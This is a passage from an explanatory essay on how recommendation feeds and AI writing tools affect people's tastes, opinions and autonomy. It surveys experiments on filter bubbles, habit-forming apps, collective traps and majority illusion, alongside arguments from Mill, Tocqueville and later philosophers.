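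These simulated shoppers also lack much of what makes people different. They have no brand loyalty, ignore prices and never tire of a product. The 2025 simulation treated whole categories as single items, so two people who buy different brands of vitamins look identical. Most importantly, the researchers wrote the rule that shoppers follow when choosing for themselves, and that rule already favours bestsellers. Simulations can show that a recommender's design can make people's choices more alike or keep them different, but they can't show how alike Amazon's real customers have become.

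*When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) proves that users of a recommender will become more similar if they tend to approve of what they already like. The proof applies to pairs of users who already share a strong enough interest, and their similarity keeps growing only if that interest is in the category with the most items. The proof explains well how a large category can absorb people who lean towards it, but it doesn't establish how many real users meet these conditions.

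### The opposite fear

People who worry about filter bubbles expect feeds to narrow each person's range and make people less alike. Critics of homogenisation expect people to become more alike, but both groups can be right that each person's range narrows. The podcast experiment is a small example of the filter-bubble effect, since each listener's range narrowed and listeners became less like one another. Most research on filter bubbles, however, is about politics.

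During the 2020 American presidential election, Meta let outside academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, reports an experiment that replaced the usual feed of thousands of consenting users with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. At the end, their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party were no different from those of people who kept the usual feed.

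In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that about half of what a typical user saw came from like-minded people and pages. They cut that share by about a third for about 23,000 users over a few months, which had no measurable effect on the users' political attitudes.

Critics pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the feed differed somewhat from normal during the experiment. A more basic problem is that the participants had already used algorithmic feeds for years, and turning the feed off for three months won't reveal any lasting effects.

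### Newer experiments on X and YouTube

An experiment on X supports this suspicion. Germain Gauthier and colleagues, in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative views on some issues, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the algorithm off didn't move a comparable amount in the opposite direction. The researchers' explanation is that people had followed some of the conservative activists the algorithm promoted, and kept following them after it was switched off.

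Other experiments changed the content of a feed without turning the algorithm off. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that used a language model to find hostile political posts on X and move them up or down the feed. They tested it on 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Moving the posts down made volunteers feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made volunteers feel about two points colder.

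Naijia Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube for *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025) and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations taken from the real algorithm. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions about gun control and the minimum wage. Because the exposure was short, the experiments are better evidence against sudden changes of opinion than against gradual ones.

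All these experiments look mainly at political attitudes, and usually at how far the average person moved. But the average can stay the same while people become more or less alike. Suppose four people score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on an opinion scale. If each moves 10 points towards the middle, they score 30, 50, 50 and 70. If each moves 10 points away from it, they score 10, 30, 70 and 90. The average is 50 in all three cases, but the variance is 500 at the start, 200 when they converge and 1,000 when they spread out. Measures of polarisation would detect some of this change, but only where opinion divides along party lines.

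The experiments also don't measure most of what Mill meant by individuality. A feed can leave a woman's political opinions unchanged while it changes her jokes, clothes, hobbies and idea of a good holiday, which she may come to share with millions of people who vote differently. A shift in opinion doesn't in itself show that someone has stopped thinking for herself. Someone who became more conservative on X may have met good arguments she hadn't heard before, or she may have copied the tone of people she saw every day. The experiment on X comes closest to testing this, because it recorded whom people chose to follow, but it can't show whether they would have made the same choices after thinking about it.

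### Does AI help make writing more alike?

Chatbots and writing assistants may also make people's work more alike by contributing some of the words and ideas. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them request ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the stories that drew on AI ideas as more creative and better written, especially when the writers were less creative themselves. But those stories were also more like one another than the ones people wrote alone.

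AI writing suggestions can also make people from different cultures write more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as food and festivals, some with AI suggestions for finishing their sentences. The suggestions changed the Indian participants' style more, making it more like the Americans', but saved them less time.

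In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that writers produced more similar essays with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback to follow instructions, but not with GPT-3, the older model it was based on. The sentences that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, and the extra similarity came from the model's contributions. This suggests that the model made the essays more alike without making the writers more alike. However, *When ChatGPT Is Gone* (2024) reports a small experiment on 61 students, in which those who had used the chatbot for several days went on producing more similar ideas after they lost access to it.

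Other researchers have found that AI can add variety. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people to think of new uses for everyday objects. As in Music Lab, participants saw what earlier participants in their own group had come up with, but some groups also saw ideas from ChatGPT. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set of ideas, although each person's ideas were no more creative. Participants still had to write their own answers, which may be why they didn't converge.

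Doshi and Hauser's stories may have been alike because the same model was prompted in the same way each time. Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman repeated the experiment in *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* (2025), but had the model generate its ideas as ten characters with different traits. The resulting stories were no more alike than those people wrote without help. Someone designing a writing assistant could copy this fairly easily, much as a shop could choose NeuMF over LightGCN. But a writer who is happy with her own story has little reason to ask for it, since she never sees how similar everyone else's are.

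## When media are hard to put down, is watching them a free choice?

A feed could take up more of people's time than they want to give it without changing their tastes or opinions. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and always regrets it resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who acts on a desire he would rather not have. But someone who happily planned to stay up would have the same viewing record. To tell the two apart, researchers have offered people ways to limit their own use, paid them to cut back, and asked what they would give for an app to disappear.

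### Why people keep watching

Media are hard to put down partly because they are habit-forming. Economists call a product habit-forming if using more of it today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. This is true of the piano as well as cigarettes, so a habit alone doesn't show that something is wrong.

Unpredictable rewards may strengthen the habit. In the 1950s the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner found that pigeons pecked a key fast and steadily when food came after an unpredictable number of pecks. Slot machines pay out in a similar way, and someone scrolling through a feed never knows whether the next video will be dull or wonderful. The link to feeds is mostly an analogy, though. Björn Lindström and colleagues found in 2021 that people post more often when likes come in faster, which suggests that likes work as rewards. But they studied posting, not watching, and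 didn't isolate the effect of unpredictability.

Designers can also remove natural stopping points. A newspaper has a last page, but an endlessly scrolling feed loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom. Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer has turned off autoplay, which requires a web browser.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), by Brennan Schaffner and colleagues, tested how much autoplay affects viewing. The researchers recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States and had a randomly chosen half turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Everyone then asked Netflix for their viewing records, which also covered the previous six months.

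Netflix viewers without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter on average, though they took only about 24 seconds longer between programmes. Schaffner told UChicago News that the usual five seconds is "hardly enough time for viewers to consider" why they opened Netflix. With 38 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The study also doesn't show that the extra 21 minutes were unwelcome, since participants disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience was worth it.

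### How a small temptation becomes a large habit

A simple model shows how habit and weak self-control can combine. Suppose that Tess's use of an app follows this rule:

minutes a day this month = 50 + temptation + half of last month's minutes a day

If nothing tempts her, she settles at 100 minutes, because 50 plus half of 100 is 100. She would choose this amount in advance, and she is content with the habit it includes. Then the company adds autoplay, which tempts her to watch 25 minutes more than she planned.

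| | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Before autoplay | 100 |
| First month | 125 |
| Second month | 137.5 |
| Third month | about 144 |
| In the long run | 150 |

The temptation alone would have added 25 minutes a day to her viewing, but it has added 50, because each month's extra viewing strengthens the next month's habit. Her phone would record 150 minutes a day without showing that she would rather have spent 50 of them on something else.

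### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated a fuller version of this model from an experiment on about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. This use averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Using less for a while also made it easier to keep using less, since use was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

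To measure self-control, the researchers gave other randomly chosen participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, and most participants couldn't override them at once. Nobody was paid to use the tool, but 78 per cent set limits tight enough to restrict them and still had them in place in the last three weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, the group given the tool used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less, a fall of 16 per cent. Someone who could stop when she meant to would have no reason to pay for such limits, but on average participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

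Allcott and colleagues then used their model to estimate how far use would fall if people had no self-control problems. Temptation directly accounted for 24 minutes a day, and habit doubled this to 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of use.

The 16 per cent was measured, but the 31 per cent depends on the model, and one result fits the model badly. If limits weaken the habit, their effect should grow from month to month, by the reverse of the process that built up Tess's viewing. Instead, the effect shrank slightly, perhaps because people lost the motivation to stick to their limits. The researchers also assumed that the limits removed all temptation. If the limits removed only some of it, self-control problems account for more than 31 per cent.

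People also spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other apps, so the limits reduced their phone use much less than their Facebook use. The researchers had guided participants through choosing limits, and they think offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. At the start, only 5 per cent of the sample were using an app to restrict their phone use.

The experiment ran in 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos filled most social media. In *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, the three economists say that newer features may have changed both the kind and amount of overuse. They also report that the people paid to cut back felt only slightly better, finding it easier to concentrate but showing no measurable change in happiness or anxiety.

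### When nobody wants to leave alone

A student with perfect self-control might still spend an hour a day on an app she wishes nobody had invented. If her friends arrange parties on Instagram and discuss them there afterwards, leaving would cut her off from those conversations. Her fear of missing out depends on what other people do, so a time limit on her own use wouldn't help.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) offered American college students real money to find out how much TikTok and Instagram users would need to be paid to leave for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic reasoning, students were getting a lot out of both apps.

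The researchers then asked about a month in which all the participating students at their university left the app together. The average user would *pay* $24 for this to happen with TikTok and $6 with Instagram. These answers can be combined by setting the value of the month without the app at zero.

| Average user's position | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone stays | −$24 | −$6 |
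| She leaves alone | −$79 | −$53 |

It makes sense for a user to stay as long as the others do, even though she would be better off if they all left. People who didn't use the apps wanted them gone even more than users did. When the researchers included these people, the average payment rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. This is good evidence that users harm those who stay away.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports why users who wanted an app gone kept using it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 per cent of the Instagram users in this group, but only 40 per cent of the TikTok users. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. As a check, the researchers asked students about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5 per cent would have preferred a world without it.

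The students' answers to different questions don't fully match. Among TikTok users, 60 per cent would have paid for the month off, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some may want a break from it more than they want it to disappear. Instagram users showed the opposite pattern, with 46 per cent willing to pay and 57 per cent preferring a world without it. The sample is also a poor guide to older adults, whose social lives rarely depend so heavily on one campus.

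### Why longer viewing can mean less value

A company that wanted only to please its users could still make them worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

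In their model, a person has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a thoughtful side, which decides whether to open the app at all. They treat the thoughtful side's preferences as the person's real ones. Some videos are "moreish", meaning that they draw the impulsive side into watching another even after the thoughtful side has had enough. The averages for one visit are:

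videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value = (v − w) ÷ (1 − q) − w × p ÷ (1 − p)

*q* is the chance, after each video, that she still wants another, and *p* is the chance that a video is moreish. A video is worth *v* to her while she wants to watch and nothing after that. She could have gained *w* by spending the same time on something else.

Suppose *v* is 2, *w* is 1, and Tess wants to watch ten videos on average, so *q* is 90 per cent. The company can make its videos more moreish, or good enough that she wants to watch more.

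| | Chance she wants another (q) | Chance a video is moreish (p) | Videos watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 90% | 80% | 14 | 6 |
| Much more moreish | 90% | 90% | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 90% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Better videos | 95% | 0% | 20 | 20 |

The company can count the videos Tess watches but can't see their value to her. Moreish videos that raise the count from 10 to 19 look almost as successful as better videos that raise it to 20, though the moreish ones leave her with hardly any benefit and the better ones double her original benefit. If 95 per cent of the videos were moreish, a visit would last 29 videos and leave her worse off than if she had never opened the app. She would then delete her account, and the company would see one of its keenest users leave suddenly.

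Videos that are hard to stop watching aren't always bad, since a gripping documentary may also be worth more to the viewer. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in such cases, engagement and value can rise together as videos become harder to stop watching, but past a certain point engagement keeps rising while value falls. Their model optimistically assumes that users correctly predict how a visit will go. In the American experiment, people who had neither payments nor limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day. Real users may therefore keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

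A person's thoughtful side may also not always be right. A man who resolves every January to watch only serious films, but enjoys comedies every evening for the rest of the year, may have misjudged himself when he made the resolution.

### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown agrees that the problem would remain even if companies had good intentions. He argues that a feed will frustrate people's second-order desires "by design" because it learns from reactions they haven't thought about. He concludes that a system would have to ask people about these desires in order to serve them. But most people ignore the controls they already have, so feeds still rely on their clicks.

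He also thinks feeds can help people work out who they are. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his mid-forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and rarely thinks about his attraction to men. Hao notices that much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he behaves like them, and wants to explore that side of himself. In a similar real case, the BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist.

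The philosopher Casey Doyle, in *Listening to algorithms* (2024), thinks there is something wrong with investigating one's own mind in this way. He compares a recommender to a court that relies on an algorithm's prediction about a defendant. The defendant can object that he shouldn't be judged by what other people like him have done. Doyle thinks we are entitled to make the same objection about our own minds, because it is up to each of us to settle what we believe, want and intend. He gives the example of the Amazon Halo, a wristband that estimated its wearer's mood from their tone of voice. It would be absurd for a man to announce that he must be angry because his wristband had classed him as angry.

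Brown replies that Doyle's argument applies only to people who accept the verdict without thinking. Hao and House treated the recommendations they received as a reason to ask themselves a question, which they then answered on their own. People sensibly use statistics about others in large decisions, such as when they ask whether parents with similar lives are glad they had children. Brown seems right about this, and Mill thought people should treat custom in much the same way.

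Hao's conclusion could still rest on a mistake, because he can't find out why he sees these posts. Brown notes that Hao might live in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many gay residents, and the feed might be responding to his address. Brown's other example is Farah, a progressive Muslim woman from a conservative family whose feed is full of posts for conservative Muslims. She decides that she must still be behaving like a conservative Muslim and sees less of her relatives. If she gets these posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population, she has distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she doesn't have.

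Even a feed that relied only on Hao's behaviour could mislead him, since its earlier recommendations would have influenced what he watched.

Giving people more control over their feeds would help with frustrated desires but might make discoveries like House's rarer. She is unlikely to have asked Spotify for a sapphic playlist before she knew she wanted one.

### Is it an addiction?

Allcott and colleagues call heavy use of social media "digital addiction", but they mean only that people form habits and struggle with self-control. Psychiatrists set a stricter standard. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling as a behavioural addiction but doesn't list social media, and researchers still disagree about how to define social media addiction. The word also matters in law, because plaintiffs in thousands of lawsuits accuse companies of designing addictive products.

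Loose definitions of addiction include most people. In the 2020 experiment, 84 per cent of participants often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, but the signs included checking one's phone on waking, which more than 70 per cent did. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood applied a stricter test in *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly* (2025) and found that about 2 per cent of American Instagram users were at risk of addiction, while 18 per cent thought they were at least somewhat addicted. People they prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it, so the word "addiction" may do some harm even when used as a warning.

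Many users also say they are content. In the 2020 experiment, 42 per cent of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19 per cent thought their phones made their lives worse. The effect of self-control problems varied widely, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. People can also value a product that they use more than they would like. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, while a single platform may be worth $50 billion or more a year to its users.

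Philosophers also disagree about what a free choice requires. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, contrast theories like Frankfurt's, which require people to endorse their own motives, with theories that require them to be able to respond to good reasons for acting differently. People who cut their use by 39 per cent for $2.50 an hour could evidently respond to a modest reason. That doesn't rule out addiction, because smokers also respond to prices. Many participants also already wanted to use their phones less, which gave them a reason to cut back, but they hadn't managed to act on it.

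Allcott and colleagues suggest considering each feature separately. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance to be without it, and merely engaging if they would choose to keep it. By this test, autoplay is probably addictive for some Netflix viewers and a convenience for others.

People's answers may depend on what they have tried. In an earlier experiment, published in 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and many used it less for weeks afterwards. Some people who now say they are happy with their use might change their minds after a month without it, while others would go straight back.

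## How does pressure from a feed differ from pressure from a majority?

A feed puts a kind of pressure on people when it keeps them watching longer than they meant to, but nobody disapproves of them. Villagers who enforce a custom make life hard for people who are different, and so does the majority that silences an author in Tocqueville's account. The company that runs a feed earns as much from a viewer with odd tastes as from one with ordinary tastes, as long as both keep watching.

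| Pressure | Who sets the standard | How a person learns it | What deviating costs | Is the pressure visible? | How to leave or change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | Earlier generations | Growing up with it | Gossip, lost help, lost marriage prospects | Often not, because people learn it as fact | Move away, or wait until neighbours stop enforcing it |
| Majority opinion | Whatever most people seem to think | Talk, newspapers, other people's silence | Isolation, a lost career | Yes, to anyone who dissents | Find allies or change people's minds |
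| Broadcast mass culture | Companies chasing the largest audience | Watching what everyone else watches | Having nothing one likes to watch | Partly, since everyone sees the same schedule | Switch off, or wait for more channels |
| Advertising | Companies with something to sell | Repeated messages, and neighbours who saw them too | Usually little, sometimes status | The advertisement is, but the targeting isn't | Ignore it or buy something else |
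| Feed | No common standard for viewers, but a formula that ranks posts | Seeing what turns up and what spreads | Nothing for viewers, a lost audience for people who post | Barely, since each person sees only their own feed | Close the app, or persuade the company to change the formula |

A villager can say exactly what custom requires of him because his neighbours will tell him, but viewers of a feed have no such rule to follow. People who post do have a standard to meet, which is the formula for getting a response. A woman whose videos get no response loses her audience as surely as if the public had turned against her.

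The pressures also differ in how people can change them. A custom weakens when enough neighbours stop enforcing it, and a majority opinion when enough people change their minds, which may take a generation. A company can change a feed for all its users in an afternoon, but the users can't. They can leave much more easily than a villager who would have to give up his land and credit, although many students stay on apps they wish didn't exist because their friends are there.

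### A town of 100 listeners

Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 70 like mainstream music, 10 like jazz, 10 like folk and 10 like metal. If they all play what they like, the chance that two residents picked at random play different kinds of music is 48 per cent. Pressure from a majority and pressure from a feed affect that chance differently.

| Pressure | What the 30 play | Chance that two residents play different kinds |
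|---|---|---|
| Custom | Mainstream music | 0% |
| Majority opinion | Mainstream music in company, their own alone | 0% in company, 48% alone |
| Six radio stations | Mainstream music or nothing | 0% among people with the radio on |
| Advertising for mainstream concerts | Their own music, except for three who switch | 45% |
| Feed | Their own music | 48% |

Under custom, children hear mainstream songs at every wedding and dance and learn that this is what music is. Most of the thirty who would have preferred something else never find that out. If disapproval keeps them to mainstream music in public, they know what they like and play it with the windows shut.

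Radio stations can produce the same uniformity without disapproving of anybody. As in the channel model, the first six stations to open will all play mainstream music, because a sixth of the 70 mainstream listeners is still more than ten. Advertising probably has the least effect. The 45 per cent figure is based on advertisers winning over one fan each of jazz, folk and metal, which may be too many, since television advertising seems to have little effect on what people buy.

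The feed lets the thirty differ again, because it can play jazz to ten people at almost no extra cost. By this measure, the town is as varied as it would be if nobody had pressured anyone.

But the system picks each track by predicting how the listener will respond. Suppose that Ruth, one of the jazz fans, has an 80 per cent chance of playing a slow ballad to the end and a 25 per cent chance of finishing a difficult record that her old teacher recommended. The feed will play her ballads. If she had chosen for herself, she might have sat through the difficult record five times and come to love it, or given up after two and gone back to the ballads. Either way, she would have learned something about her taste by making the decision. However, when the town had only its six radio stations, she had no jazz to choose from. The feed may therefore have given her more say over what she hears than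 she had before, though less than she could have.

### Does a feed strengthen the majority?

A feed shows how many people reacted to each post, whereas Tocqueville's Americans had to guess from conversation what most people thought. Oktar and Lombrozo observe in *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs* that ratings guide what people buy, likes guide what they share and polls guide how they vote. In the Music Lab experiment, seeing how often others had downloaded a song similarly influenced visitors' choices.

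Crowds can also punish more people, faster. In *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?* (2024), the legal scholar Vincent Blasi describes how people can now organise mass harassment or drown out a speaker's message. He adds that old remarks are easy to store and retrieve, which must make speakers more cautious. On this evidence, pressure from a feed seems to be majority pressure with a visible count of approval.

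Reaction counts on a feed measure the people who reacted rather than the majority, and even fewer people write the posts. According to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10 per cent of users produce more than 90 per cent of political content online.

Suppose a town of 100 residents is arguing about whether to ban cars from the high street. Ten residents write 90 of every 100 posts about it, and eight of those ten want the ban. Of the other 90 residents, 20 want it. Only 28 residents support the ban, but about 74 of every 100 posts do. Anyone who judges by the posts will think opponents of the ban are a small minority, when they outnumber its supporters by more than two to one.

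Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel compare social media to a funhouse mirror. In an abstract reproduced in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *social media makes you weird* (2024), they argue that the norms people see online are often more extreme than the ones they live by offline. In *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?*, Van Bavel remarks that people online seem as furious about the last episode of a television series as about anything else. Seeing these distorted norms can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which people who hold the majority view believe they are in the minority. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* gives the example of Americans who mostly wanted their country to act together with others abroad, though many of them thought most people wanted it to act alone.

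Popular people further distort our sense of what is common. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2016), in *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks*, start from the fact that most people have fewer friends than their friends have, because popular people appear on so many lists of friends. Whatever popular people do therefore looks more common than it is. In one example, only three people in a network of 14 are, say, heavy drinkers. Those three have so many friends that each of the other 11 finds that at least half of their friends drink heavily. If three less popular people are the drinkers instead, everyone finds that fewer than half of their friends drink heavily. When people copy what most of their friends seem to do, the whole network takes up heavy drinking in the first case but not in the second.

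The researchers then tried this on real networks, including Twitter users, political blogs and the email of employees at the energy company Enron. When a fifth of the people in one of these networks had a trait, and they were mostly the best connected, as many as 60 to 70 per cent of people saw it in more than half of their contacts. Because Lerman and her colleagues chose who had the trait, their results show how badly a network can mislead people when its popular members share an opinion, but not how often that happens. *Friendship paradox biases perceptions in directed networks* shows that on platforms where people follow accounts that don't follow them back, the distortion is larger when a popular account's followers follow few others, since they pay more attention to each one.

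Surveys confirm that people misjudge how many users are behind what they see. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked what share of accounts on the discussion site Reddit had posted a severely toxic comment in an 18-month period. The average guess over three surveys was about 41 per cent, but the true figure was 3.1 per cent. Those accounts had written a third of everything on the site. People guessed that volume nearly correctly, so they seem to have noticed how much these accounts wrote but assumed that many more people had written it.

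How much people overestimate the share of severely toxic accounts depends on the definition. Lee and colleagues counted a comment as severely toxic if software predicted that nine in ten people would find it so. With a threshold of five in ten, a third of accounts qualify, and the average guess is only about 8 percentage points too high. The mistake seems to affect people's view of others. Those who learned the true figure felt better and saw less moral decline in their fellow Americans, although they trusted human nature no more than before.

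A small share of posts can also change what people plan to do. *Behavioral contagion on social media* reports an experiment in which people saw feeds where some posts showed users' faces. They were as willing to show their own face when a fifth of the posts showed faces as when four fifths did. The experiment measured intentions, which may differ from what people would actually have posted.

So feeds probably do strengthen something like majority rule, but in a way that favors whoever posts most. Blasi quotes an 1836 essay in which Mill already complained that influence went to "not he who speaks most wisely, but he who speaks most frequently".

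### What people hold back online

A false majority silences people only if they take notice of it. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013), Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and counted the times someone typed more than a few characters and then didn't post them within ten minutes. During that time, 71 per cent of users did this at least once. People held back posts more often than comments, perhaps because it is harder to know who will read a post.

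People delete a sentence before posting it for many reasons, often because it is dull. Das and Kramer found that users whose friends had more varied politics tended to hold back less, which we would not expect if they mainly feared disagreement.

The Pew Research Center asked about fear of disagreement more directly in a 2013 survey, published as *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* (2014). It asked 1,801 American adults whether they would discuss Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance. While 86 per cent would do so in person, only 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users would post about it there. Facebook users were about twice as likely to say they would join a discussion on the site if they thought their Facebook friends agreed with them. This is a stronger link than most research on the spiral of silence has found, but the survey covered a single issue and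 recorded only what people said they would do. Some people may also have been unwilling to post because they used Facebook for things like holiday photographs, rather than because they feared disagreement.

*Perception and misperception of social corrections* compares people in Britain and the Arab Gulf states, and finds that both groups misjudge how others feel about objecting to posts that demean women or exclude people. It examines three barriers to speaking up: fear of damaging a relationship, fear of harming others, and the belief that it would do no good. People can believe that speaking up is useless without being afraid of anyone.

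Misjudging the crowd can also make people bolder. *Modeling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system* points out that people tend to assume others share their views, which can encourage them to voice unpopular opinions. Those who disagree may meanwhile stay quiet.

These findings are about what people say, which a feed affects differently from what they watch or hear. Ruth can listen to jazz through headphones and nobody will know. If she posts that she can't stand the town's favourite singer, her employer, her aunt and several thousand strangers may read it, and any of them can find it again in ten years. The same feed may therefore weaken the majority's influence on what people listen to and strengthen its influence on what they say in public.

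### Does a feed free people from the majority?

One argument for feeds is that they can help people like Ruth escape the majority. She is one of ten jazz fans in her town, but a feed can introduce her to jazz fans everywhere. A single ally made Asch's subjects far harder to sway, and almost anyone can find one online. Blasi also welcomes the fact that new voices can reach large audiences, and he thinks the pace of change makes people less likely to worship custom.

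In *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, the philosopher John Danaher (2019) doubts that technology companies have more power over people's choices than anyone had before. The Catholic Church once shaped the choices of many Europeans all day and throughout their lives. A typical European now has more varied options, even if software arranges them.

A feed may most benefit people whose communities hid other ways of life from them. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, imagine someone who grows up in an insular religious community where leaders restrict information and fix people's roles by sex. As an adult she is free to leave, but she has absorbed the community's idea of what a person can be. With a phone, she may see lives she had never considered. But a feed that learns from her reactions will start with what she already responds to,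 so it may first show her more sermons.

The groups that minorities form online can be demanding too. Blasi notes that people can now police their allies as well as confirm their own biases. A metal fan who admits to liking one mainstream song may get more trouble from other metal fans than he ever got from his town. Simmel would have expected this of a small circle. An online group has less power than a village because it rarely controls anyone's job or harvest, but its members may dread losing it if it is the only place they have found people like themselves.

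Feeds can also harm people who don't need an escape. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, recall Pariser's argument that as each person's experience becomes more individual, people lose the experiences they had in common. When the town had one dance hall, a jazz band might play there once a year and annoy most of the 70, but one or two of them might discover that they liked it. If everyone has their own feed, the 70 might never hear the band. Mill wanted people to live differently partly so that others could learn from how it turned out, which they can't do if they never see it.

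Spotify's personalised podcast recommendations made listeners less alike but narrowed what each of them heard, so being different from one's neighbours is weak evidence of having escaped a feed's influence.

### A guide that each person meets alone

Danaher sees something close to Tocqueville's soft despotism in software that suggests routes, news stories, films and people to talk to. He borrows the term "micro-domination" from Tom O'Shea, who used it to describe how disabled people can depend on others' goodwill to get up, eat or go outside. No single decision is serious enough to take to court, but together such decisions determine how a person lives.

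Danaher thinks that software adds two things to older kinds of influence. One is what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls the *hypernudge*. A nudge steers people by changing how options are laid out, without forbidding any of them, such as putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria. Every customer sees the same layout, which may stay the same for years. A feed arranges the options separately for each person and rearranges them as it collects data, faster than anyone can notice and adjust.

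The other is isolation. People who lived under the same master could recognise one another's complaints and resist together. On this argument, users of personalised software become "the unique victims of a personalised algorithmic master". If Ruth thinks her feed has grown shallow, her neighbour can't confirm it, because his feed is full of metal.

Such power can be hard to see until one tries to avoid it. Danaher describes how Janet Vertesi, an expert on large-scale data, tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. She had to keep it off social media and stop using credit cards for anything to do with the baby, and her behaviour was eventually flagged as possibly criminal. The case is more about online shopping and surveillance than feeds, but it shows how hard it can be to go unobserved.

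A person may be unfree even if whoever has power over them is kind. Rubel and colleagues imagine a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission, which he gives. Nobody has interfered with her, but her vote depends on his goodwill. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, say that she lacks freedom for that reason. A feed that suits its user is similar in some ways, since the company can change it without asking her. Unlike the wife, though, the user can switch to a different app, and she may not care much if this one gets worse.

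The comparison with soft despotism is weakest here. A citizen of Tocqueville's state had no choice about his government's rules and couldn't switch to a rival government. Danaher himself warns against treating people as helpless, since they decide whether to let these tools into their lives. He adds that it is easy to exaggerate how personalised these systems are, because they draw general patterns from the data of very many people. If so, Ruth and others like her do come under the same influence, though they may not know who the others are.

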